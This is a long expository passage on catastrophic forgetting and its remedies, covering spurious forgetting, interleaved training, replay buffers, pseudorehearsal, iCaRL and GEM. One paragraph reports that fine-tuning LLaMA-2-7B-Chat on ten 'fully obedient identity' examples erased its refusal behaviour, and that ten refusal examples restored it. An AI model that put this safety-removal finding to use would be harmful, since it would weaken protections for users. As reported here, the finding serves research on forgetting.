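After all ten tasks, a probe on the first block did better on the first task than the whole network ever had. Trivedi and Melwani suggest that later training refined the early features. If so, the score measures how useful those features are for classifying photographs, and much of it may have nothing to do with memory of the first task. They did not probe a network that had never trained on that task, so their results cannot separate memory from the usefulness of the features. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of methods that deliberately remove a class from an image network, includes such a reference network, retrained without the class. In that study too, probes could still pick out the removed class after some methods had cut accuracy on it to zero.

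The other evidence is weaker than it looks. Training a new output layer is nearly the same procedure as probing the last block, so the two results aren't independent evidence. Trivedi and Melwani also count it as evidence that copies of the weights saved after each task still perform that task, but later training doesn't change a saved copy. They report the first task's original accuracy as 54.8% in one place and 63.0% in another, and with the higher figure the recovery would be about two-thirds. The probe results cover only the first task. They also tried to restore the first task by moving the final weights in the same direction that training on that task had moved them, and this failed in every configuration. All the recovery they achieved required the old task's labelled data.

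### Spurious forgetting in language models

With facts, a researcher can design a test whose training data do not contain the answers. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented 200,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a language model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them. They then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0), and later about 20,000 new people (Task 1).

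Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of Task 1. Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model at many points, trained each copy for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions and tested it on the other half. This training could restore the model's ability to answer such questions, but it could not teach the answers to the test questions. A model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. Copies taken during the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the copy taken at the end of Task 1 still scored 96%.

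Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their account, performance depends on both a model's stored knowledge and its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge in the form the task requires. They say the early steps of Task 1 undid the alignment. They found a similar pattern in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a model trained to refuse harmful requests. Training it on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity cut its safety score from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten examples of refusals then restored the score to about 99%.

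Recovery without any old data was much harder. The best method tried, freezing the lowest layers during Task 1, raised final accuracy on Task 0 from 11% to 44%. Storing a fifth of the old data and mixing it into training gave 77%. Nearly all the facts were still in the model, but more than half would have stayed inaccessible to a developer who had thrown away the old questions.

### Facts that come back without old data

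Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a case in which further training on the new facts alone restores some of the old ones. They trained a small transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, with 2,000 people in each. For every attribute, they split the possible answers at random into two halves, one for the people in A and the other for the people in B, so only people in A could come from Boston, for example. Once the model could recall all of these facts, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people and nothing else.

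When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from the second half, recall of B hardly changed at first, but recall of A collapsed to 12% well before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered before starting a slow decline that did not reverse, which Palit and colleagues call erosion.

When performance on A was at its lowest, the model had come to favour the wrong half of the answers, but it still ranked the correct answer first within the right half for 86% of the facts in A.

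Palit and colleagues explain the three phases with a much simpler network. It turns a description of the question, the key, into a hidden state, rescales that state to a fixed length and computes a score for each possible answer. The rescaling is called normalization, and every transformer contains layers that do it. Keys resemble each other because questions do: "The hometown of X is" looks much the same for any X. Let $\alpha$ be the share that all keys have in common, and let $\bar\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state, averaged over the new facts. The hidden state $h$ of an old fact then moves at a rate of approximately

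$$\frac{dh}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction. Palit and colleagues call this the common shift. All the new answers lie in the second half, so the shift favours that half, and its answers outscore the correct ones for the facts in A. The old states barely move relative to one another. If the new answers come from both halves, the errors largely cancel in the average, and the shift favours neither half.

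Normalization explains the recovery. A hidden state consists of a part specific to its fact and the shared shift. If these have lengths 3 and 4 and lie at right angles, the whole state has length 5. Rescaling it to length 1 leaves the specific part with 0.6, whereas without the shift it would have had 1. A growing shift therefore drowns out what is specific to each fact. Early in fine-tuning this lowers the loss, because the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts one by one, the shift gets in their way, and gradient descent reduces it. In the simplified theory, the length $s$ of the shift grows or shrinks according to the sign of

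$$\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{shared}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{specific}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the length of the specific part. The two $\gamma$ terms measure how far the shared direction and the specific parts favour the correct new answers over the model's current predictions. The first soon drops to about zero, because the shared direction can only help the model choose the right half. The second starts negative, so the shift grows, and it turns positive as the model learns the new facts, so the shift shrinks. The old facts moved with the same shift, and they come back with it. In the simple network without normalization, the second term disappears and A never recovers.

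The timing of the collapse in the transformer fits this account. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the collapse bottomed out anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but by then the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts.

Erosion instead happens because each new fact also pushes individual old facts by different amounts, depending on how similar their keys are to its own. Nothing in training reverses these small pushes, so they add up. When the simple network got a fact in A wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a randomly chosen new fact.

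Palit and colleagues tested whether the shift causes the collapse by averaging the change in the transformer's answer scores over all facts in A about the same attribute, then subtracting that average. The subtraction removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

They then turned to OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, and followed 422 real facts, of which it recalled 87% before fine-tuning. Questions about these facts take many forms, so there was no single average to subtract. Instead, Palit and colleagues took the total change in each weight matrix since fine-tuning began and removed its strongest mode, the largest single component of the change. They tried two kinds of new fact. One was about invented people with randomly assigned employers and birthplaces, and the other was about real products and their manufacturers. The table gives recall in percent:

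| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, strongest mode removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, strongest mode removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Removing a random component of the same size did not change recall of the old facts. Recall of old facts about invented people partly recovered without intervention, but recall of those about real products kept declining even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training never reverses the shift. This explanation needs more evidence, because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and the study tested only one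 pretrained model.

The edit also made the model lose many of the new facts, but it did more than undo part of the fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues compared the models at the same level of new learning. With 66% of the product facts learned, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts, while the unedited model had recalled 72% when it passed that level during fine-tuning. The difference is modest at that stage.

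They suggest that the common shift may be one concrete form of the lost task alignment that Zheng and colleagues describe. In both cases a single change hid many facts at once.

### Which losses can be reversed

Forgetting is easiest to reverse when it has the same cause for every old item, such as an output layer biased towards recent classes, a lost answer format or a common shift. One correction then repairs all the items, which is probably why ten refusals were enough to restore LLaMA's behaviour on other requests. When forgetting is specific to one item, as when the model's answer about a single fact has shifted towards another answer, correcting related facts does little to restore it.

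A recovery procedure can distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge that is only out of reach if the procedure cannot supply the missing answers itself. Retraining on half of the questions and testing on the other half works when the facts are arbitrary, since knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's. Subtracting an average or removing part of a weight change also works. Any knowledge recovered this way was still in the network. Knowledge that stays missing is probably erased, although a better correction might still recover some of it.

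Probes and savings both involve training on the old material, so they need an additional comparison. A probe's accuracy should be compared with that of a probe on a network that had the same later training but never learned the old task, and only the accuracy above that reference counts as memory. Savings should be compared with how quickly the network learns new material of equal difficulty, as in the arithmetic experiment.

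Replaying a few old facts also helps more at the bottom of the collapse than at the end of training. Palit and colleagues mixed 16 of the 128 facts in A into every batch of new ones in their simple network and measured recall of the other 112. Replay raised recall from 17% to 50% at the bottom of the collapse, but only from 54% to 62% at the end of training, after erosion had set in.

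## Why does interleaved training prevent forgetting?

Mixing 16 old facts into each batch helped Palit and colleagues' network because training then included part of the loss on the old facts. Interleaved training includes all of the old loss. Each step depends on the errors on every task, so training moves towards weights that suit all the tasks, not only the latest one.

### The summed loss

Suppose each batch holds equal numbers of examples from task A and task B. Gradient descent then lowers the sum of the two losses, $L_A + L_B$, whose gradient is $g_A + g_B$. (Averaging over the batch instead of adding only rescales the step.) The earlier formula for one small step now gives the change in A's loss as

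$$\Delta L_A \approx -\eta\,\left(\lVert g_A \rVert^2 + g_A \cdot g_B\right)$$

The second term is the effect of B's examples on A's loss, and it raises that loss when the dot product is negative. The first term comes from A's own examples and can only lower A's loss. It is negligible near A's minimum, where $g_A$ is almost zero. As B's examples move the weights away from that minimum, $g_A$ grows. The first term grows with the square of $g_A$'s length, while the second grows only in proportion to it.

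For example, let $g_B$ have length 1 and point opposite to $g_A$. When $g_A$ has length 0.1, the two terms are 0.01 and −0.1, so the step harms A. The terms cancel when $g_A$ has length 1, and the step improves A when $g_A$ is longer than that.

Training on B alone stops when $g_B$, the gradient of B's loss, is zero, regardless of the loss on A. Training on the sum of the two losses stops when $g_A + g_B$ is zero. At that point, either both gradients are zero and the weights suit both tasks, or the gradients are equal and opposite and the weights are a compromise between the tasks.

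The network with two weights shows the first outcome. Task A has the input (1, 1) and the target 2, task B has the input (1, 0) and the target 0, and the weights (0, 2) solve both. From zero weights, with a learning rate of 0.25, one step on the summed loss leads to (1, 1), because B's output is already correct and only A's example produces an error. Training then continues as follows:

| Weights | A's gradient | B's gradient | Sum | Output for A (target 2) | Output for B (target 0) |
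|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (0.5, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.5, 1.25) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| (0.375, 1.375) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0.75, 0) | (0.25, −0.5) | 1.75 | 0.375 |

At (1, 1), A's gradient is zero, so the next step is the same as a step on B alone, and A's output falls to 1.5. This is a small version of the stability gap. On the following step, A's example raises the first weight by as much as B's example lowers it, so that weight doesn't change. A's example also raises the second weight, which B's example never changes. Twenty steps after (1, 1), the weights are about (0.01, 1.98).

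### Alternating between whole tasks

The examples of A and B do not have to share a batch. If single steps on A and on B alternate, the weights barely move in between, and two small steps add up to nearly one step on the summed loss. In the two-weight network, even a much coarser alternation works, in which each phase continues until the network has solved the current task:

| Phase | Weights at the end | Output for A (target 2) | Output for B (target 0) |
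|---|---|---|---|
| First on A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| First on B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Second on A | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Second on B | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Third on A | (0.25, 1.75) | 2 | 0.25 |
| Third on B | (0, 1.75) | 1.75 | 0 |

Each phase on A raises both weights by the same amount, and the following phase on B reverses the increase in the first weight but leaves the second unchanged. The weights therefore approach (0, 2), and A's error after each B phase is 1, then 0.5, then 0.25.

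*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* shows how quickly alternating between any two tasks that share a solution brings the weights to that solution. With one example per task, each phase after the first multiplies the remaining distance by the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) are 45° apart, so a full cycle of two phases halves the distance. If they were 10° apart, a cycle would remove only 3% of it.

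The loss can be small even when training approaches the shared solution slowly, because when two inputs are nearly parallel, weights that solve one task almost solve the other. After a single pass through A and B, forgetting can be greatest when the inputs are 45° apart. After five cycles, the worst angle is about 18°, and the average loss on the two tasks is at most about 0.02 if the inputs and the shared solution have length 1 or less. Similar tasks therefore cause little forgetting at first but take the longest to reconcile completely.

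When there are many tasks, their order also matters. A linear network that sees each task only once can forget almost everything if the order is badly chosen. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, proved that a random order prevents this, even if no task is repeated. They showed that training a linear network on one task until it is solved is equivalent to a single gradient step on a slightly modified loss. A random sequence of tasks therefore behaves like ordinary training on shuffled examples, with a whole task in place of each example.

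For tasks trained in random order, one proven upper limit on forgetting shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of tasks, so halving the limit takes 16 times as many tasks. The proof covers only linear networks. Unlike the best earlier limit for random orders, this one does not depend on the number of weights.

### When no weights suit every task

These proofs assume that some set of weights solves all the tasks. Evron and colleagues say that the assumption also rules out cases where forgetting helps because a new task contradicts an old one.

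Ibrahim's circuits are the plainest example of contradictory tasks. In task A, the input (1, 0) should produce 1 and the input (0, 1) should produce 0. Task B reverses these answers. When an input's target is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, the output that minimizes squared error is 0.5. Interleaved training would therefore settle on 0.5 for both inputs and get both tasks wrong, while sequential training would at least get the latest one right.

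Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Free-Recipe Limit*, compared conflicting and non-conflicting tasks. They fine-tuned language models on pairs of skills from competition mathematics, either one skill after the other or with the two interleaved. Interleaving gave a higher exact-match score on all six pairs, by 0.048 on average. Forgetting of the skill trained first accounted for 76% of this advantage. Researchers customarily test only the skill trained last, which would have missed this forgetting.

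To create a conflict, they then split a collection of problems at random into two halves and wrote the answers to each half in a different notation. Both notations were correct, but a model could use only one at a time. The schedule changed which notation the models used, but it now made no measurable difference to how well they solved the problems. The share of answers in one notation differed between the two schedules by 0.27 for one collection and 0.44 for another, compared with 0.005 when both halves used the same notation.

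The difference disappeared when Chen and colleagues stated the required notation in each training input. McCloskey and Cohen's list context had served the same purpose in the "dax" experiment, because it turned one question with two contradictory answers into two questions with one answer each. Chen and colleagues constructed these conflicts themselves, and the one they drew from real public data turned out to involve notations that their scoring treated as equal. Their experiment shows the effect of a conflict, but not how common conflicts are.

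Gradient descent must also be able to reach the shared weights. In the two-weight network it always can, if the steps are small enough. This isn't guaranteed in networks with hidden layers, so the evidence that gradient descent can reach such weights there comes from experiments in which interleaved training succeeds.

### The penguin experiment

McClelland and colleagues studied interleaving in a network that already held organised knowledge, which a network can't get from lists of arbitrary word pairs. They used David Rumelhart's network, which learned simple facts about living things. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", it had to turn on the output units for every correct completion, here "grow", "move" and "fly". The other relations were "isa", "has" and "is".

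Each concept had its own input unit, so the network could learn that a robin is similar to a canary only from the facts it was trained on. McClelland and colleagues trained it for 500 epochs with all the facts interleaved, and compared the patterns of activity that eight of the concepts produced in a hidden layer. After 25 epochs, the similarities between the patterns were essentially random, with the oak closer to the canary than to the pine. After 200, the plants had separated from the animals. After 500, the trees, flowers, birds and fish formed four distinct pairs.

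These groupings let the network generalise. When McClelland and colleagues added a sparrow and trained the network only on what kind of thing a sparrow is, the network gave it a pattern like those of the robin and the canary. It then correctly answered the other questions about sparrows that have the same answer for both of those birds.

They then taught the trained network about the penguin, a bird that can swim but can't fly. In "focused" learning, they presented only the penguin facts, over and over. In interleaved learning, they added the penguin facts to the full set and continued training on all of it. They used the same learning rate in both cases. They measured error as the total difference between the actual and correct outputs, both for the penguin and averaged over the 15 original concepts paired with "can".

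Focused learning taught the network about the penguin much faster, but it damaged the older knowledge. The network came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because fish can do everything a penguin can, while its answers about other birds became much worse. The damage was smaller than in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment but far larger than with interleaving.

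Interleaved learning caused hardly any interference, and the network eventually learned the penguin too. This was slower than training on the penguin alone, because the other facts took up most of the training and the network learned less from each presentation of the penguin.

The second slowdown comes from training on the summed loss. Whenever a penguin example lowers the output for "fly" in a way that affects all birds, the robin and canary examples raise it again. Only changes that apply to the penguin alone can accumulate, and the network has to learn them gradually.

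### Why the learning must be slow

McClelland and colleagues argue that interleaving needs small steps as well as mixed examples, and that this holds for many learning rules besides backpropagation. Consider a rule that moves a single weight a fraction $\epsilon$ of the way towards each new value $x$:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \epsilon\,(x - w)$$

If the step size $\epsilon$ is 1, the weight equals the last value. If $\epsilon$ is small, the weight becomes a running average over many recent values. For example, if the values alternate between 2 and 0, the weight jumps between 2 and 0 with $\epsilon = 1$, but with $\epsilon = 0.1$ it soon stays between about 0.95 and 1.05. Mixing the examples therefore helps only if the steps are small enough for the network to average over the mixture.

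A second reason applies to networks with hidden layers. The best change to one weight depends on the values of the others, so if all the weights change a lot at once, each change undermines the others.

McClelland and colleagues drew three principles from their simulations. A network finds weights that capture the structure of a domain only through gradual, interleaved learning. If a network has already learned part of the domain, learning new information rapidly causes catastrophic interference. The network can learn new material without interference if the material is introduced gradually and mixed with continued exposure to the old material.

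### A replay system in the brain

McClelland and colleagues used these principles to explain a puzzle about human memory. In 1957 William Scoville and Brenda Milner described a patient, HM, whose surgery had removed the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue on both sides of the brain. His memory was severely impaired for events after the operation and in the weeks and months before it, but he apparently kept much older memories. Other patients have lost memories from as far back as 15 years or more before their brain damage. In two studies, rats with damage to this region within a day of an experience remembered it no better than chance, while rats with later damage remembered it much better. Memories therefore seem to depend on the hippocampus at first and to become independent of it over time.

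In their proposal, the hippocampus stores each new experience quickly, in patterns of activity that overlap very little, so storing one does little damage to the others. It later replays these experiences to the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, during recall, rest and sleep. Each replay changes the connections in the neocortex only slightly. Over many replays, mixed with other experiences, the neocortex learns the new memory in the way Rumelhart's network learned about the penguin. Changing the neocortex directly and quickly would damage what it had already learned.

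In the 1995 proposal, the fast store holds the new material, and continued experience supplies most of the old. Most machine-learning replay reverses these roles, with a buffer feeding old examples back while the network trains on new ones.

Some direct evidence came from recordings in rats, which showed that groups of hippocampal cells that were active together while the animals explored a place were active together again during later rest and sleep. But McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that there was little direct evidence that the hippocampus reinstates patterns in the neocortex, the step their account most depends on. They also cited a personal communication from Michael Merzenich, who had found that highly repetitive movements can make the relevant areas of sensory cortex lose their distinctions, and that practicing a mixture of exercises can correct the resulting movement disorder.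 This resembles the difference between focused and interleaved learning, although it could have other causes.

### Phasing out the old sums

The experiments so far set full interleaving against a strict sequence. Hetherington and Seidenberg tested something in between for arithmetic, a schedule that brought in new sums while it gradually withdrew the old ones. Each set held 13 sums that appeared in no other set. The table shows how many copies of each set the network trained on per epoch:

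| Stage | Ones | Twos | Threes | Fours | Fives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | | | | |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | | | |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | | |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| 5 | | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The first four stages lasted ten epochs each. When the twos were added, performance on the ones dipped slightly for a few epochs and then recovered. Later stages showed the same pattern, and the dip at the fourth stage was noticeably smaller.

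The fifth stage left out the ones, and the error on them began to rise slowly. After 35 epochs without them, or 2,730 presentations of other sums, the network still answered 11.8 of the 13 correctly on average, or 91%. By comparison, the network trained in strict sequence answered about one in eight of the ones correctly after 40 epochs on the twos alone, or 640 presentations.

The network retained the ones through a long stretch without practice. The summed loss alone can't explain this, since the ones were no longer in it. One likely reason is that the network had already learned most of the sums used in the final stage. Small errors produce small weight changes, which would do little damage to the ones. The network may also have learned something general about addition, which would help it with the ones even if it had forgotten the individual answers. A control network trained on everything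 except the ones would have separated these explanations, but Hetherington and Seidenberg did not run this control. Each of the ones also received 60 presentations in this schedule, compared with 40 in the strict sequence.

### How shuffling became the default

Interleaving was standard practice before anyone proposed it as a remedy. The main reason was, and still is, statistical.

The full gradient is the average of the gradients of all the training examples, and computing it at every step takes far too long. The chapter "Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent" in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a standard image network that trains on 1.28 million photographs in batches of 256. Ninety passes through the photographs take 450,000 steps. The same number of steps with the full gradient would take 5,000 times as much computation.

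Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from a small random batch. If every example is equally likely to be in the batch, the estimate is correct on average, and the random errors in successive batches tend to cancel. In practice, the software shuffles the whole data set at the start of each epoch and cuts it into batches, which makes the errors cancel better over the epoch.

Sequential training breaks this assumption. A batch drawn only from task B gives an unbiased estimate of B's gradient but a biased estimate of the gradient for A and B together. This bias lasts throughout B's training, so it never averages out. From this point of view, catastrophic forgetting happens because stochastic gradient descent receives samples that do not represent the data it is supposed to fit.

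*Ordering of training inputs for a neural network learner* (Wang et al., 2018) describes the typical practice of drawing each batch uniformly across the categories in the data. It adds that researchers often choose such procedures by trial and error, and that few formal studies had examined how the order and composition of the training data affect the result, so the use of interleaving was also partly habit.

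Joint training on shuffled data from all tasks is also the baseline for judging other methods. Most continual learning research aims to match its performance without keeping all the old data.

### Recent tests

Interleaving still works in newer kinds of network. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) reports a test of Flan-T5-Base, a small language model, on mathematics problems and natural language inference (judging whether one statement follows from another). The model scored 16.5% on inference after training on mathematics alone, but 86.2% after training on an equal mixture of the two, close to the 86.9% it scored after training on inference alone.

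Accuracy in mathematics was 12.0% both with and without the mixture. This is weaker evidence that interleaving doesn't impair learning of the new task, because the model may have been too small to do much better at mathematics on any training schedule.

Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more demanding comparison with a simulated car that learned to park by trial and error. The car had to enter a marked space within a time limit and without colliding. The four tasks differed only in the angle of the spaces, which were perpendicular to the road, at 25°, at 50° or parallel to it. The researchers trained each of three learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and Drama) on the tasks separately, in sequence and interleaved.

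In the sequential runs, each task received 500,000 steps. PPO and Drama lost most of their ability at perpendicular parking soon after training switched to the 25° spaces. Over the whole sequence, PPO's backward transfer was −0.90, where −1 means going from perfect success to complete failure on every earlier task. SAC kept its ability at perpendicular parking for longer because it replays stored experience, but then lost it too.

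In the interleaved runs, the program picked one of the four tasks at random for each parking attempt. Training lasted two million steps, so each task again received about 500,000. All three algorithms ended with success rates similar to those of agents trained on a single task. The sequential failures therefore did not come from a lack of capacity.

Interleaving protects what a network is able to learn, but it does not make a badly specified task learnable. It only matched the single-task results, which were poor for parallel parking. Even with a million steps on that task alone, PPO succeeded in only about 60% of attempts. The reward penalised a car for facing the wrong way in a parallel space, although the direction made no difference to the task. After Nolle and colleagues changed the reward and adjusted the training settings, PPO learned to parallel park.

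Task order also affected the sequential runs. When parallel parking came first, the agents did worse on the other three tasks than in the original order, perhaps because the difficult first task gave them habits that were hard to undo. An interleaved schedule has no first task, so this problem did not arise. But Nolle and colleagues point out that interleaving requires knowing all the tasks when training starts. If a fifth kind of parking space were added later, the designer could interleave it only by training on the first four again.

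## How is replay done, and how much old data does it need?

Replay gives much of the benefit of interleaved training without reusing all of the old data. In the parking experiment, a designer could save some of the car's attempts at the first four kinds of space and mix them into training on a fifth. *Online Continual Learning* (2025), a systematic review of methods that learn from a stream of data, lists replay among the most widely adopted techniques.

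### The basic algorithm

Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019), in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*, describe a simple version:

1. Start with an empty replay buffer that has room for a fixed number of examples.
2. Take a small batch of new examples from the current task (ten in their experiments).
3. Draw a batch of the same size at random from the buffer.
4. Take one gradient step on the two batches together.
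5. Decide which of the new examples to store, and which stored ones to overwrite if the buffer is full. Then go back to step 2.

Without the buffer, this is ordinary sequential training. With it, each step follows the average of two gradients:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \tfrac{\eta}{2}\,(g_{\text{new}} + g_{\text{buffer}})$$

The second gradient only estimates the gradient of the loss on all the old data, because the buffer holds a small part of that data and training repeatedly uses the same examples.

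Old examples make up half of every batch, however many old tasks there are, so each old task's share shrinks as the sequence grows. While the network learns its second task, half of each batch comes from the first task. By the eleventh task, that half is split among ten old tasks, and each contributes about one example in twenty.

### What to keep in the buffer

The buffer soon fills up, and the amount of data still to come is usually unknown. Reservoir sampling handles this by giving every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. It stores every example until the buffer is full. After that, when the $n$th example arrives, it draws a random whole number from 1 to $n$. If that number matches one of the buffer's slots, the new example replaces the one stored there. Otherwise the new example is discarded.

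Suppose the buffer has two slots. Examples 1 and 2 go straight in. Example 3 gets in with probability 2/3. It overwrites each of the first two with probability 1/3, so each of them remains with probability 2/3. Example 4 gets in with probability 1/2. Each example already in the buffer survives this step with probability 3/4, so each of the first three is still there with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. In general, after $n$ examples, a buffer with $M$ slots holds each one with probability $M/n$.

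Reservoir sampling gives every image the same chance of being in the buffer, but it doesn't guarantee that every class is represented. Chaudhry and colleagues tested a buffer of 85 images on a sequence of tasks with 85 classes. With an average of one slot per class, a given class has roughly a 37% chance of having no image in the buffer. They found that reservoir sampling often pushed out some of the earlier classes when the memory was this small, which increased forgetting.

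Class-balanced storage gives each class the same number of slots. One method uses a ring buffer for each class, a short queue in which every new example replaces the oldest. This requires knowing the number of classes in advance, and slots for classes that haven't arrived yet stay empty. Another method starts with a large quota per class and reduces it as new classes arrive. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016) allowed 2,000 stored images in total, or 200 per class after ten classes and 20 per class after a hundred.

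The same scheme works with tasks in place of classes. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) applies it to robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. After $N$ tasks, the buffer keeps a random $20\%/N$ of the recorded attempts at each task. With 100 attempts per task, it would hold 20 attempts after the first task, 10 per task after two tasks, and 5 per task after four.

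Chaudhry and colleagues also combined the two rules, using reservoir sampling until some class has only one example left and then switching to balanced storage. In the test with 85 slots, this hybrid did at least as well as either rule alone throughout the sequence.

### From recent items to all items

Psychologists called this idea rehearsal. In *Catastrophic Forgetting, Rehearsal and Pseudorehearsal*, Anthony Robins (1995) began by repeating some of Ratcliff's experiments, including a simple "recency" form of rehearsal. The network trains on each new item together with the few items it learned just before. This was of limited use because it protects the newest of the old items but never trains the network on the earliest ones again.

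Robins then tried "sweep" rehearsal, in which each pass through the training set pairs the new item with a fresh random selection of old ones. Each pass uses only a few old items, but over many passes the selections cover everything the network has learned. Robins found this very successful at reducing forgetting. Sweep rehearsal is close to the algorithm above, with a buffer large enough to hold all the old data.

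### Rehearsing without the old data

Sweep rehearsal needs the old items, which may no longer exist. Robins's answer was pseudorehearsal, which works as follows:

1. Before training on new material, generate a set of random inputs.
2. Feed each one through the network and record the output. The input and its output form a "pseudoitem".
3. Train on the new material and the pseudoitems together.

The pseudoitems are samples of what the network currently computes, not of the original data. Training on them discourages the network from changing its outputs.

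The network with two weights shows how this works. After training on task A, its weights are (1, 1). A random input of (0.5, 1) gives an output of 1.5, and that pair becomes a pseudoitem. A second random input, (1, 0.5), also gives 1.5. The table shows where training on task B ends up when the network rehearses different material alongside it:

| Rehearsed alongside B | Final weights | Output for A (target 2) | Output for B (target 0) |
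|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| One pseudoitem | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both pseudoitems | (0.31, 1.55) | 1.86 | 0.31 |
| A's real example | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

One pseudoitem halves the damage to A. Two protect A better but stop the network from fully learning B, because they also preserve its old, wrong answer to B's input. With only two weights, the network can't easily change one answer without changing others. A larger network can change its answers near a new input while keeping them nearly the same elsewhere. Robins interpreted pseudorehearsal this way, as preserving most of a learned function while changing one part of it.

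Random inputs suit small networks whose real inputs also look random. They are a poor substitute for photographs, because random pixels look like static, and a network's outputs on static do little to constrain its outputs on photographs. Generative replay, which *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) groups with pseudorehearsal, replaces the random inputs with realistic ones. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) trained two networks side by side, a generator that learns to produce images like the training data and a solver that learns the task. When a new task arrives, the old generator produces images and the old solver labels them. A new solver then trains on a mixture of these and the real examples from the new task. A new generator trains on the same mixture of images, so that it can produce both kinds when the next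 task arrives.

*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) gives the solver's loss as

$$r\,L_{\text{real}} + (1-r)\,L_{\text{generated}}$$

where $r$ sets the weight of the new task. The second term measures how far the new solver's answers on generated images differ from the old solver's. A later version by van de Ven and colleagues builds the generator into the main network and replays hidden activity instead of complete images.

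### What later methods do with stored examples

Most later methods went back to storing real examples. They differ mainly in what they ask the network to do with them.

Rebuffi and colleagues designed iCaRL for class-incremental learning. When new classes arrive, iCaRL runs the existing network on all the new and stored images and records its outputs for the old classes. It then trains the network on these images with a classification loss for the new classes and a knowledge distillation loss that uses the recorded outputs.

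iCaRL classifies an image by averaging the hidden activity that each class's stored images produce, then picking the class whose average is closest to the new image's activity. It recomputes these averages from the stored images, so they stay current as the hidden layers change. It does not use the output layer to classify, since that layer's weights for old classes can stop matching the changed hidden layers.

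Rebuffi and colleagues tested versions of the method with parts removed. They split CIFAR-100 into batches of 2, 10 or 50 classes, and averaged accuracy over all the stages, in percent:

| Version | 2 classes at a time | 10 at a time | 50 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full iCaRL | 57.0 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| Stored images and distillation, classifying by output layer | 36.6 | 59.3 | 68.2 |
| Stored images only, classifying by output layer | 57.0 | 58.1 | 61.5 |
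| Distillation only, no stored images | 11.7 | 44.4 | 64.5 |

The stored images matter most when the data arrive in many small pieces. When classes arrive 50 at a time, the network has to retain the old classes through only one update, and distillation alone does better than stored images alone. When they arrive two at a time, plain replay matches the full method, and adding distillation to replay without changing the classifier makes the result much worse.

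Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected a network trained directly on the stored examples to overfit, memorising those few examples without keeping the general skill. Their method, GEM, instead uses the stored examples to check the new task's gradient. It computes the gradient of the loss on each old task's stored examples. If the new task's gradient has a negative dot product with any of these, GEM replaces it with the nearest gradient whose dot products with them are all zero or more.

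In the two-weight network, GEM cannot prevent the damage from the first step on B, because A's gradient is still zero. At the second step, the nearest permitted gradient is (0.5, −0.5). A step along it lowers the error on B and leaves A's output at 1.5. Repeating this leads to the weights (0, 1.5). This basic form of GEM therefore prevents further damage but does not undo the first step's damage, whereas replay would bring A's output back to 2. In practice, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato add a small constant that favours steps that improve old tasks.

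Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether replaying a small set of stored examples causes overfitting. They trained networks in a single pass through 17 CIFAR-100 tasks of five classes each, telling the network which task it was being tested on. Sequential training reached an average accuracy of 40.6%, and joint training reached 68.3%. Plain replay with a ring buffer holding one image per class reached 56.2%, even though the network saw each stored image about 30 times during the last task alone. A more efficient variant of GEM reached 54.9%.

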